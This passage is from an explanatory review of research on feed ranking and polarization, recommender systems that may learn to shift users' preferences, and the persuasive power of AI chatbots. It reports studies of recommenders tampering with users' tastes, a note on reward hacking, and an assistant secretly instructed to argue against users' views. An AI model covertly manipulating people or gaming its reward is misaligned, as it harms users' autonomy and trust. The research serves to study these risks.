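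A second experiment, with 1,534 people, compared a ranking based only on clicks with one that had the bonus of 100 and kept separate lists for left, right and centre. Under the second ranking, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist news. Centrists' choices did not change significantly.

The experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues shows that a feedback loop can occur, but its settings were extreme. A click followed by a like counted 101 times as much as a click alone, and the two rankings differed in personalization as well as in this bonus. The articles also stayed the same, so the experiment didn't test whether writers adapt. The researchers measured what people clicked, but not what they came to believe.

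In *Ranking for engagement* (2026), Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio used Italian surveys from before and after Facebook's 2018 change to look for an effect on attitudes. Because Facebook made the change for all users at once, this approach could pick up any adaptation by parties and publishers. The researchers compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who did not. After the change, the share of the online group who placed themselves outside the moderate centre rose by 4.6 percentage points relative to the others (95% interval 1.3 to 7.9), from an overall average of 36%. Affective polarization also rose. The article reports an increase of about 0.9 standard deviations, but the figures in its table imply 0.12.

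The increase in non-moderate views became significant from the third month after the change, as we might expect if parties and publishers needed time to adapt. But Italy also held a general election in March 2018, and people who follow politics online may have reacted to it differently from others. The results held when Germano and colleagues removed January to March, but the remaining months all came after the election. The surveys did not ask who used Facebook, so the researchers had to use internet use as a proxy.

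Adaptation is the most convincing reason to think the experiments underestimate the effect of ranking. But the Italian estimate of 0.12 is no larger than the effect Gauthier and colleagues found on individual users of X.

The Facebook experiments may also have started too late to test the 2018 ranking at its worst. Hagey and Horwitz report that in spring 2020 Facebook stopped boosting civic and health posts based on how much people further down the sharing chain were likely to reshare and discuss them. By 1 October 2020, a week into the experiments, Facebook had also cut the weight of an angry reaction from 5 to zero, according to Stars and Stripes.

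### Could small effects build up over years?

The feed changes in these experiments lasted a few months at most, while many people have used the platforms for over a decade. Whether this difference matters depends on how quickly a feed's effects fade after the feed changes.

Suppose years of ranked feeds have made people more hostile to the other party, and a researcher then removes the ranking for 12 weeks. Suppose also that the experiment can rule out changes larger than 0.03 standard deviations, roughly the precision of the Facebook studies. If a fixed share of the built-up hostility fades each week, the largest built-up effect the experiment could miss is 0.03 standard deviations divided by the share that fades in 12 weeks.

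| Fades each week | Fades in 12 weeks | Largest built-up effect the experiment could miss |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | Almost 100% | 0.03 s.d. |
| 10% | 72% | 0.04 s.d. |
| 1% | 11% | 0.26 s.d. |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.5 s.d. |

So the null results rule out a large cumulative effect only if such effects fade fairly fast. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that effects on attitudes usually do, and the treatments for partisan hostility that Holliday and colleagues reviewed lost three-quarters of their effect within a week. But those were mostly brief treatments. Years of daily reading could have more lasting effects, such as changing which party people feel loyal to or which accounts they follow.

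Long-term trends make the effect in the bottom row of the table very unlikely, since 2.5 standard deviations is more than twice the forty-year rise in American affective polarization. An effect of 0.26 is harder to rule out, because other changes in a country could hide it.

Some longer-term evidence on false beliefs comes from *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, which followed two large groups of Americans, one during the 2020 election and one during the COVID-19 pandemic, and combined surveys with records of their online activity. Use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. The study was not a randomized experiment and did not isolate the algorithm, but if misinformation in feeds were steadily worsening people's judgement, we might expect to see it in these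 data.

### Could averages hide a badly affected few?

If a feed moved 1% of users by a full standard deviation and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect would be 0.01 standard deviations. No feed experiment so far would have detected an effect that small, even though 1% of American adult accounts on Facebook is about 2.3 million.

A study can analyze such people separately, but estimates from small groups are imprecise. An experiment with 23,000 participants would include about 230 of them. If half of them got the new feed and half got the old one, the margin of error would be about 0.26 standard deviations. The study could then detect a shift of 1 standard deviation, provided the researchers knew in advance whom to look at, but not a shift of 0.2.

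Exposure to false and extreme content is concentrated among a small share of users. Budak and colleagues report that 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposure to links from dubious websites around the 2016 election, and that about 6% of YouTube users accounted for 80% of exposure to extremist channels in late 2020. On Facebook in 2020, sources repeatedly flagged by fact-checkers supplied only 1.1% of what the median user saw, according to UTS. For the most exposed 2.5% of users, they supplied about 60% of the political and social content from Pages and groups.

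These figures are reassuring about the general public, since content that most people rarely see is unlikely to have changed many of their minds. They are also a reason to worry about the fringe, because a few thousand people are enough for a riot or a harassment campaign. Budak and colleagues draw both conclusions, and want platforms to measure and be held accountable for exposure among the heaviest consumers as well as the average user.

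Heavy exposure does not show that the content changed these people, or that an algorithm led them to it. Budak and colleagues think people's demand for such content matters more than algorithms. They note that only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations in one study led to extremist channels. They also note that when the far-right network Parler went offline in 2021, its users consumed just as much fringe content on other sites. But earlier recommendations may have helped create that demand.

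*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* found no detectable effect even among the heaviest consumers of flagged sources, but its estimates for that group were less precise. On Facebook, the experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts the average participant would have seen each day.

Exposure may also have grown since 2020. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, and the researchers warn that exposure to falsehoods "could increase considerably". Not everyone accepts that the problem is confined to a fringe. Scientific American describes a "vigorous debate" among academics, including another commentary in *Nature* arguing that misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than people think.

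The argument about concentration is also narrower than it may appear. Budak and colleagues discuss false and extremist content and explicitly set aside ordinary divisive posts, which are far more common, especially on X. The effects of those posts should be easier to see in an average.

### Which people and platforms are missing?

The largest feed experiments recruited American adults on Facebook, Instagram, X or Reddit. Americans can check what they see in a feed against many other news sources, and most already have firm opinions about the two parties. A feed could have more influence where independent news is scarce or distrusted.

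Platforms also put less effort into moderating content outside the United States. Budak and colleagues report that only 13% of the hours Facebook spent finding and removing or labelling misleading content in 2020 went to material from other countries. As of 2021, Facebook offered its service in 110 languages but had reviewers for only 70. People in many countries are therefore likely to see more false content, and larger effects there are plausible. But the deactivation experiments in Bosnia and Cyprus and the roll-out study of Myanmar did not find a consistent pattern of greater harm, so we can't assume that the American results are a lower limit.

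Much of the evidence about TikTok and younger users concerns what they see. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Democracy in the feed* describes a study of what several platforms showed to profiles of young users in Germany in January and February 2025. The hashtag of the far-right party AfD appeared on TikTok after 11 or 12 minutes on average, faster than any other party's, and accounted for 40–50% of political posts. But fewer than 5% of the 2.6 million videos were political, so the hashtag appeared on only about 2% of all the videos, and a party's opponents use its hashtag too.

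Teenagers may be easier to influence than the adults in the experiments, since many have yet to settle on a party. In their mock-platform experiments, Epstein and Robertson found large shifts among people with almost no prior opinion, but teenagers, unlike those participants, also hear about politics from parents, friends and teachers. Nyhan and colleagues found that recent joiners on Facebook responded no differently from long-standing users, but they studied only adults.

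TikTok would also need a different kind of experiment. Its main feed depends so little on whom people follow that switching a user to a chronological feed would replace almost everything they watch. Researchers would learn more by changing one feature of the ranking at a time. Piccardi and colleagues did this with hostile posts on X, using a browser extension, but browser extensions don't work in TikTok's phone app.

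## Could a recommender learn to change its users so that they are easier to predict?

The studies so far treat changes in opinion as a side effect of ranking. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that such changes may instead be part of how an algorithm gets clicks. An algorithm could get clicks by showing people what they already like, but Russell described another way: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, so an algorithm that learns from experience might learn to make people more extreme. Russell believed that this was already happening and that its consequences included a resurgence of fascism.

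zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted this passage and accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way. What zdgroff doubted was that existing ones do.

### The argument as a decision process

Russell's argument applies most directly to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe recommendation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form of such a problem. It has five parts:

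- The state is the software's record of what it has recommended to the user and how the user responded. It doesn't include the user's preferences, which the software can't see.
- An action is a recommendation.
- The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action. These probabilities also depend on the user's hidden preferences, which earlier recommendations may have changed.
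- The reward is a measure of engagement, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click.
- The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

The software learns to maximize the expected value of

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward from the first recommendation, r₂ from the second, and so on. If γ is 0, only the next click counts, and the recommender is short-sighted (researchers say "myopic"). If γ is close to 1, it is far-sighted.

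Suppose a user clicks on 50% of balanced news posts and 30% of partisan ones. Seeing one partisan post, whether or not they click on it, raises their chance of clicking on the next partisan post to 80%. The recommender has two posts to show.

| First post | Second post | Expected clicks, first | Expected clicks, second | Total (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
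| Balanced | Partisan | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Partisan | Balanced | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Partisan | Partisan | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

A short-sighted recommender shows the balanced post both times, because a 50% chance of a click is better than 30%, and the user's tastes stay as they were. A far-sighted one gives up 0.2 expected clicks on the first post to gain 0.3 on the second, which increases its discounted total whenever γ is above two-thirds. The user also becomes easier to predict, because someone who guesses "click" will now be right 80% of the time instead of 50%. This predictability is useful to the platform only because it comes with more clicks, since a user who ignored every post would be perfectly predictable too.

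A recommender can learn to make its users easier to predict without any concept of persuasion, as long as it has enough data to detect that partisan posts tend to be followed by more clicks.

### What the simulations assumed and found

Researchers have tested the idea on simulated users, whose preferences they can observe directly. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether making a learner short-sighted is enough to prevent the problem. They call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the learner doesn't act on it.

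In one of their tests, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating earns a full point more in the next. The researchers set γ to 0, so the learner should always defect, and with ordinary training it did. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this change, large populations often learned to cooperate. Each learner was still short-sighted, but the selection process favoured learners whose earlier moves had raised their later scores.

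Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a toy news recommender. They assumed that showing an article always increases a user's interest in its topic, and that people who like what they see come back more often. Any recommender would therefore change users' interests somewhat, but population-based training made the change faster and larger. Only learners that predicted clicks with more than 60% accuracy showed this extra shift. The mix of users also changed, and a single type usually dominated after a few hundred steps. So a recommender can also make its audience more predictable by driving some people away, without changing anyone's mind.

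Real platforms do something like this selection when they test versions of their software on users for weeks and keep the ones that increase use. In principle, this could favour a version that shifts people's tastes even if its ranking model predicts only the next click, although Krueger and colleagues did not test that case.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated political persuasion more directly. Their recommender showed each user 30 posts in a row, choosing each one from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One of the five types of user, "strong left", began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Whenever left- or right-wing users saw a post from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on posts from their own side.

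The software learned a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed a left-wing user centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's politics. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, which got few clicks but pushed the user further left. It then showed left-wing posts for the rest of the session. It did the reverse for right-wing users, and showed centrist posts to centrists, whose tastes it could not usefully shift.

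The strategy depends on opposing posts polarizing people, an assumption that Kasirzadeh and Evans based partly on a 2018 Twitter experiment by Bail and colleagues in which only Republicans' views shifted significantly. Nyhan and colleagues later raised the share of posts from the other side in people's Facebook feeds and found no significant change in attitudes. Even in the simulation, the strategy brought little benefit, since a crude alternative earned similar rewards by showing random posts for the first third of the session and then sticking with whichever source had done best. The learning algorithm still settled on the polarizing strategy each time the researchers retrained it.

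*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell et al., 2022) compared short-sighted and far-sighted recommenders and tried to prevent unwanted shifts in users' tastes. The researchers represented each user's tastes as a point on a circle, with two regions where users choose less randomly and so engage more. They also assumed that users drift towards tastes that the feed will satisfy.

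The table shows how engaging the items users chose were, scored by three sets of tastes: the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
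| Far-sighted, penalized for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing things they would not have valued at the start. The short-sighted one shifted users in the same direction, but less. So a short-sighted recommender can change tastes too, although it did not in the two-post example.

The penalized version did much better on the last two measures, as expected, because its training objective included both. Its engagement was about 30% lower, at 5.28 compared with 7.49. The researchers describe this reduction as slight, but a company might not accept it. They also acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive, and that not all real settings will be like this.

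All three simulations show that a learner can discover this strategy when it works on the simulated users, but they can't show that it works on real people, who may also resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their own tastes. In the long run, the recommendations no longer directly affect these users' opinions.

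### Do platforms' recommenders look that far ahead?

X's published ranking score adds up the predicted probabilities of immediate reactions to a post, so it doesn't account for longer-term effects on the user. Using a more powerful model doesn't change that. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the code X released in January 2026 replaced hand-written rules with a model based on Grok, the company's chatbot technology, but the model still estimates relevance from a user's past likes, replies and shares.

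YouTube has used reinforcement learning since at least 2018. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube system that treated the user's changing interests as a state and added up rewards over time, though only over 4 to 10 hours. It was one of many programs that suggested candidate videos, which a separate model then ranked.

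The length of that window matters because shifting someone's tastes loses clicks at first and gains them only later. Suppose that in the earlier example it takes 50 partisan posts, rather than one, to raise the click rate from 30% to 80%. Those posts lose 0.2 clicks each, or 10 in total, and each later post gains 0.3. The recommender would need 34 more posts to come out ahead. If the window covers only 60 posts, it gets more clicks by leaving the user's tastes alone.

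One improvement to the YouTube system increased viewing time by 0.85%, but both versions in that test used the same reward, so the gain does not show that looking ahead helped. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly notes that the researchers never tested different discount factors and that users' states did not change in their simulations.

The clearest example of a far-sighted system is at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) trained software to minimize the time before users return to the app, over an unlimited number of future sessions. In a live test, the software increased how often people opened the app by 0.45% and the number of daily users by 0.2%. Kuaishou then launched it fully.

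Even this system does not look far ahead. Its discount factor is 0.95 per session, so the wait after the fifteenth session counts about half as much as the wait after the first. Someone who opens the app three times a day reaches the fifteenth session in five days. After a month, a wait counts only about 1% as much as the first. The system also chooses videos only indirectly, by setting eight weights in a ranking formula for predicted reactions such as likes, follows and watch time. It could learn that videos which lead people to follow new accounts bring them back sooner, but it has no direct way to select partisan videos, for example.

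Newer recommenders use language-model technology, and some also use reinforcement learning, but mostly for purposes other than changing users. *PLUM* (2025) describes a language model that YouTube adapted to generate recommendations by training it further on user behaviour and then on supervised examples. Kuaishou tested a generative recommender on feeds with 400 million daily users, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). Its best version increased time in the app by 0.54% on the main feed and 1.24% on a lighter version of the app. That system used reinforcement learning, with rewards from a model of what users prefer. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) lists "potential reward hacking" as a weakness of that approach, meaning that the software might learn to score well without pleasing users. The second version therefore also learns from real users' reactions. *ReCast* (2026)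 uses reinforcement learning to get better at picking a particular target item, and the method in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) counts rewards only within a single session.

*Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a short-sighted algorithm will also choose the far-sighted policy if engineers add the right bonus to its reward. In the two-post example, the bonus would be the expected clicks from the second post, which are 0.8 after a partisan post and 0.5 after a balanced one. The partisan post then scores 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 and the balanced one 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, so a recommender that maximizes only the current score picks the partisan post.

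Pinterest uses bonuses of roughly this kind. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) report that the industry has moved from short-term signals towards long-term use, but that reinforcement learning is still hard to run in practice. They instead looked for early behaviour that predicts people will become regular users, and rewarded the ranking model for producing it. Saving images and exploring varied topics in depth were good signs of regular use, but skimming many topics was a bad sign. One reward, which doubles the training weight of images that people engage with outside their established interests, increased the share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest by 0.18%.

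So optimizing for long-term use does not necessarily narrow people's tastes, at least on Pinterest, a site for recipes and home decoration. But Pinterest's engineers did set out to change users' interests, so we still have to ask which changes are objectionable.

### When is a change of taste manipulation?

People's tastes change anyway, and often for good reasons. Krueger and colleagues note that removing an incentive to change people's preferences is different from adding an incentive to preserve them. An incentive to preserve preferences could stop people from changing their minds after hearing a good argument.

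Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a test for "user tampering", in which a recommender exploits its influence on users' preferences. Their test compares the recommender with one trained the same way in a world where recommendations have no effect on preferences. If the two would make different choices, the real one is tampering. The far-sighted recommender in the two-post example fails this test, because it would have learned to show two balanced posts if partisan posts had no effect on tastes.

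Now suppose the user clicks on 60% of partisan posts from the start. A short-sighted recommender would show partisan posts in both worlds, so it passes the test, even though it changes the user's tastes just as much. Helpful behaviour can also fail the test, because the test identifies how a change came about, not whether it was bad for the person. For example, a music service exploits its influence if it plays a beginner accessible jazz because people who get used to it go on to enjoy harder pieces.

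Another approach is to limit the size of the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping how far a system may move someone's preferences, both in total and in a single step. Both caps require a baseline for how the person would have changed otherwise. Carroll and colleagues used a random recommender as their baseline, but people don't develop their tastes by watching random videos. In their simulation, people's tastes also drifted under random recommendations, in the opposite direction from where the trained recommenders pushed them. The person's original tastes are no better as a baseline, because any growth would then count as damage.

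It is also hard to tell from behaviour whether tastes have changed. Suppose a platform promotes documentaries for a month, and a user who had rarely seen one keeps watching them afterwards. The campaign may have given the user a new taste or revealed one they already had. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains how a campaign can reveal an existing taste. If the software underestimates someone's interest in a category, it rarely shows that category and so never gets the data to correct the estimate. A temporary campaign supplies that data, and engagement stays higher even though the person's preferences haven't changed.

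### Does field evidence support Russell's claim?

Russell's claim is true only if recommendations change people, the changed people engage more, and the software learns to exploit this.

There is some evidence for the first two. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranked feed changed people's opinions and which accounts they followed. D'Ignazi and colleagues found that people with strong views were more likely to like or share the articles they clicked on. But this is only a correlation, so making a moderate person more extreme might not make them more likely to like or share what they click on.

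We lack evidence for the third. In the forum discussion, a commenter called reallyeli suggested a simpler explanation for extreme recommendations. People click on extreme content, so software that maximizes clicks shows it to them. Users may become more extreme as a result, but the software would have made the same choices if they hadn't. The effect Gauthier and colleagues found on X fits this explanation well, since X's formula rewards immediate reactions.

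zdgroff also argued that any gain from changing people would be lost in the noise, and would be small beside the gain from showing them what they already like. The point about noise is weaker for the largest platforms. Cai and colleagues report that on short-video platforms a change of 0.01% in the share of users who return is statistically significant, so a company could detect a very small benefit. The second point still stands, and the experiment with YouTube bots by Hosseinmardi and colleagues gives it some support. Recommendations there were less partisan than what heavy far-right viewers chose for themselves, which is not what we would expect from software that had learned to make people more extreme.

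Russell's argument therefore correctly describes an incentive, but the field evidence tests it only indirectly. To test it directly, researchers would need to show that a recommender accepts fewer clicks now to change the user in a way that leads to more clicks later. Reallyeli suggested offering an algorithm two items, one that more people click on and another that fewer people click on but that polarizes those who do. A platform could also train two versions of its recommender that differ only in their discount factor, assign them to users at random, and survey those users' opinions. The published tests at YouTube, Kuaishou and Pinterest measured viewing time, visits and clicks, but not changes in users' opinions.

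## How persuasive is AI, and does that carry over to feeds?

Engineers train recommenders to increase clicks and viewing time, and any change in users' opinions is a by-product. But anyone can instruct a chatbot to change someone's mind, and in experiments such chatbots have changed opinions much more than any feed has. In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss politics with the chatbot. When researchers hid the persuasion in people's everyday use of an AI assistant, it had almost no effect.

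### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The typical chatbot moved people 9.4 points towards its side, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

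The researchers gave the models eight strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Training also made models more persuasive. In one method, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added only about 1.6 points.

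The more persuasive models were often less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o reached only 62% when instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. A model pushed to produce more facts may run out of accurate ones. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not change more minds.

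### Voters, conspiracy believers and professional persuaders

Opinions on candidates are usually harder to change than opinions on policies. But in experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, brief conversations with chatbots shifted voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* reports that a conversation of about six minutes moved support in the United States by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia.

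Chatbots can also weaken firmly held beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence tailored to each person. Their belief fell by about 20%. Several later experiments found similar effects. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) showed that the effect does not depend on people knowing they are talking to a machine. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, found that the effect persisted through most changes to how the dialogue worked.

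In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans talk to an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, and found that AI could also increase belief in the theory.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their 6,923 participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. AI shifted their views on British policy issues by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people, 6.9 for professional canvassers, and 8.3 for 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

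In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to AI gave 21 pence more than a control group, while those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave 7 pence more. So AI can change behaviour as well as survey answers, at least when the stakes are small.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

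None of this shows what happens when people use AI for their own purposes. To find out, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). After four weeks of use, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups for the next eight weeks.

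The topic was universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional government payment to everyone. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it can come up naturally when people ask about work or money, so it should have been an easy topic for hidden persuasion.

For 1,422 people, the assistant had a secret instruction to argue against their view of UBI in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation and only when there was a natural opening. For example, if someone who supported UBI asked whether AI might take their job, the assistant could answer normally and add a remark about the drawbacks of UBI. Another 1,106 people used the assistant without this instruction. The remaining 632 did the same, but in the final survey they also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

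| | Hidden, over eight weeks | Open, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in views on UBI | 0.034 s.d. | 0.36 s.d. |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Words in sentences naming UBI, per conversation (median) | 54 | 212 |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the hidden persuasion. The hidden persuasion's effect on views of UBI is significant only in a one-sided test, which counts only movement in the predicted direction. Its effect on the hypothetical vote is not significant at all, so the true effect could be zero, but it could also be more than 3 points.

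### Why did the hidden arguments do so little?

People saw very little persuasion over the eight weeks. On average, the assistant argued its assigned side in only 1.2 conversations per person. After five weeks, it had mentioned UBI to a third of the group. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen to create more openings, but 40% of the group still never saw UBI mentioned.

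Correcting for this roughly doubles the effect. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised a person's chance of seeing at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only people who saw such an argument, its effect on them was 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 s.d., which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

The timing of the survey may explain some of the remaining gap. People answered questions about UBI immediately after the open conversation, but many in the hidden group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. Among people who had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect of seeing an argument was 0.14 s.d. This was an unplanned comparison of people who may differ in other ways, but it suggests that the effect of a passing remark fades quickly.

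Secrecy does not seem to be the main reason. Before the UBI experiment, Velez and colleagues paid the same pool of people to discuss social media with the assistant. For a random half, they secretly instructed it to argue that social media is good for mental health. The others got a balanced account. The hidden advocacy moved opinions by 0.17 s.d., five times as much as the hidden arguments about UBI, probably because this time people had come to talk about social media.

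Even the brief remarks about UBI made people in the hidden group slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant felt biased and was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

### Is a feed more like the hidden arguments or the open conversation?

Like the hidden arguments, a political post in a feed is short, and it appears unrequested among other things the user came to see. But feeds can deliver far more political posts. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded on X were political, so someone who scrolls past 100 posts sees about 50 political ones, compared with 1.2 hidden arguments in two months.

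The UBI experiment is therefore good evidence that occasional remarks do little, but it doesn't show what a daily stream of posts does. Velez and colleagues found that people with more openings for UBI did not change their minds more, but the third with the most openings saw only about one more argument than the third with the fewest. X's ranked feed moved opinions by 0.12 s.d. in seven weeks, more than three times the hidden effect, perhaps because a daily feed gives people more exposure.

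Another difference is that the assistant always argued against the person's existing view, while much of what people see in feeds comes from their own side. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views when the AI argued against those views, but not more confident when it agreed. If posts work the same way, a feed that mostly agrees with people may have little effect.

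### What does a conversation have that a feed lacks?

A conversation with AI makes people read and respond, but reading alone accounts for much of the persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that a 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 points, and that a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. AI-written posts could therefore be persuasive too if people read them as carefully as they read a message in a paid survey, but people can scroll past posts in a feed.

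Tailoring AI's arguments to each person's profile makes them little more persuasive, though many people fear it. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving the models information such as a person's age, party and initial opinion raised the effect by 0.43 points, from a base of 8.5. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant advantage for messages that GPT-4 had tailored to individuals.

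Responding to what someone has just said is a different kind of tailoring, and these results do not rule out that it matters. It might explain part of the 3.6 points that conversation added. A feed can't answer a reader's objection, even if it uses a detailed profile to choose posts.

**Dense factual argument** is the best-supported explanation for AI's advantage over people. In the 2026 study, AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of debaters who had practised against it.

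The restriction changed both length and speed, so it does not prove that the number of claims caused the drop in persuasion. The extra claims may explain why AI beats debaters, but the restricted AI still moved people by nearly 10 points, which was most of the original effect. A typical post has room for far fewer than 12 claims, so the effect would probably shrink more in a feed.

People can be persuaded without consenting to it, as the hidden advocacy for social media showed, and also when they know the chatbot's aim, as in the experiments by Lin and colleagues. What they think of the source seems to matter more. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that ChatGPT was worse at correcting misconceptions about economics when people thought it was politically biased. But knowing that AI wrote a message may not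 make it less persuasive. In an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, described by Hedrih (2026) in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*, labeling messages as AI-generated made no difference to how persuasive they were.

### How long do the effects last?

| Subject | Effect at first | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | Belief down about 20% | Still present after 2 months |
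| British policy issues, 2025 | About 9 points | 36–42% of it left after 1 month |
| Social media and mental health | 0.17 s.d. | 0.10 after 3 weeks; 0.03 after about 9 (not significant) |
| British policy issues, 2026 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Charity donations | 21 pence more per £1 | Not detectable after 4.5 months |

The effects of conversations with AI can last for months, but most of the effect on policy views disappears. In the 2026 study, AI's effect had fallen by about 85% when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect.

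The remaining effect suggests that some participants really changed their minds. Some might have changed their answers right after a conversation to please the researchers, but they would have had little reason to keep doing so months later.

We don't know how long the effects on views of UBI last. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the hidden persuasion had so little effect. As a result, they also didn't measure whether the much larger effect of the open conversation lasted. These experiments also don't show whether the effects of repeated long conversations would add up, or whether later ones would mostly restore what had faded since the first.

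### Would people choose to have these conversations?

A message can change someone's mind only if the person receives it and accepts it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, argue that estimates of AI's influence need to include both steps. Most experiments guarantee that people receive the message by paying them to take part.

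Some evidence suggests that people enjoy talking about politics with AI once they start. Participants in the 2025 experiments could stop after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but Hackenburg and colleagues report that they continued for seven on average. The participants had signed up for paid surveys, though, and the researchers doubt that many others would choose such demanding discussions.

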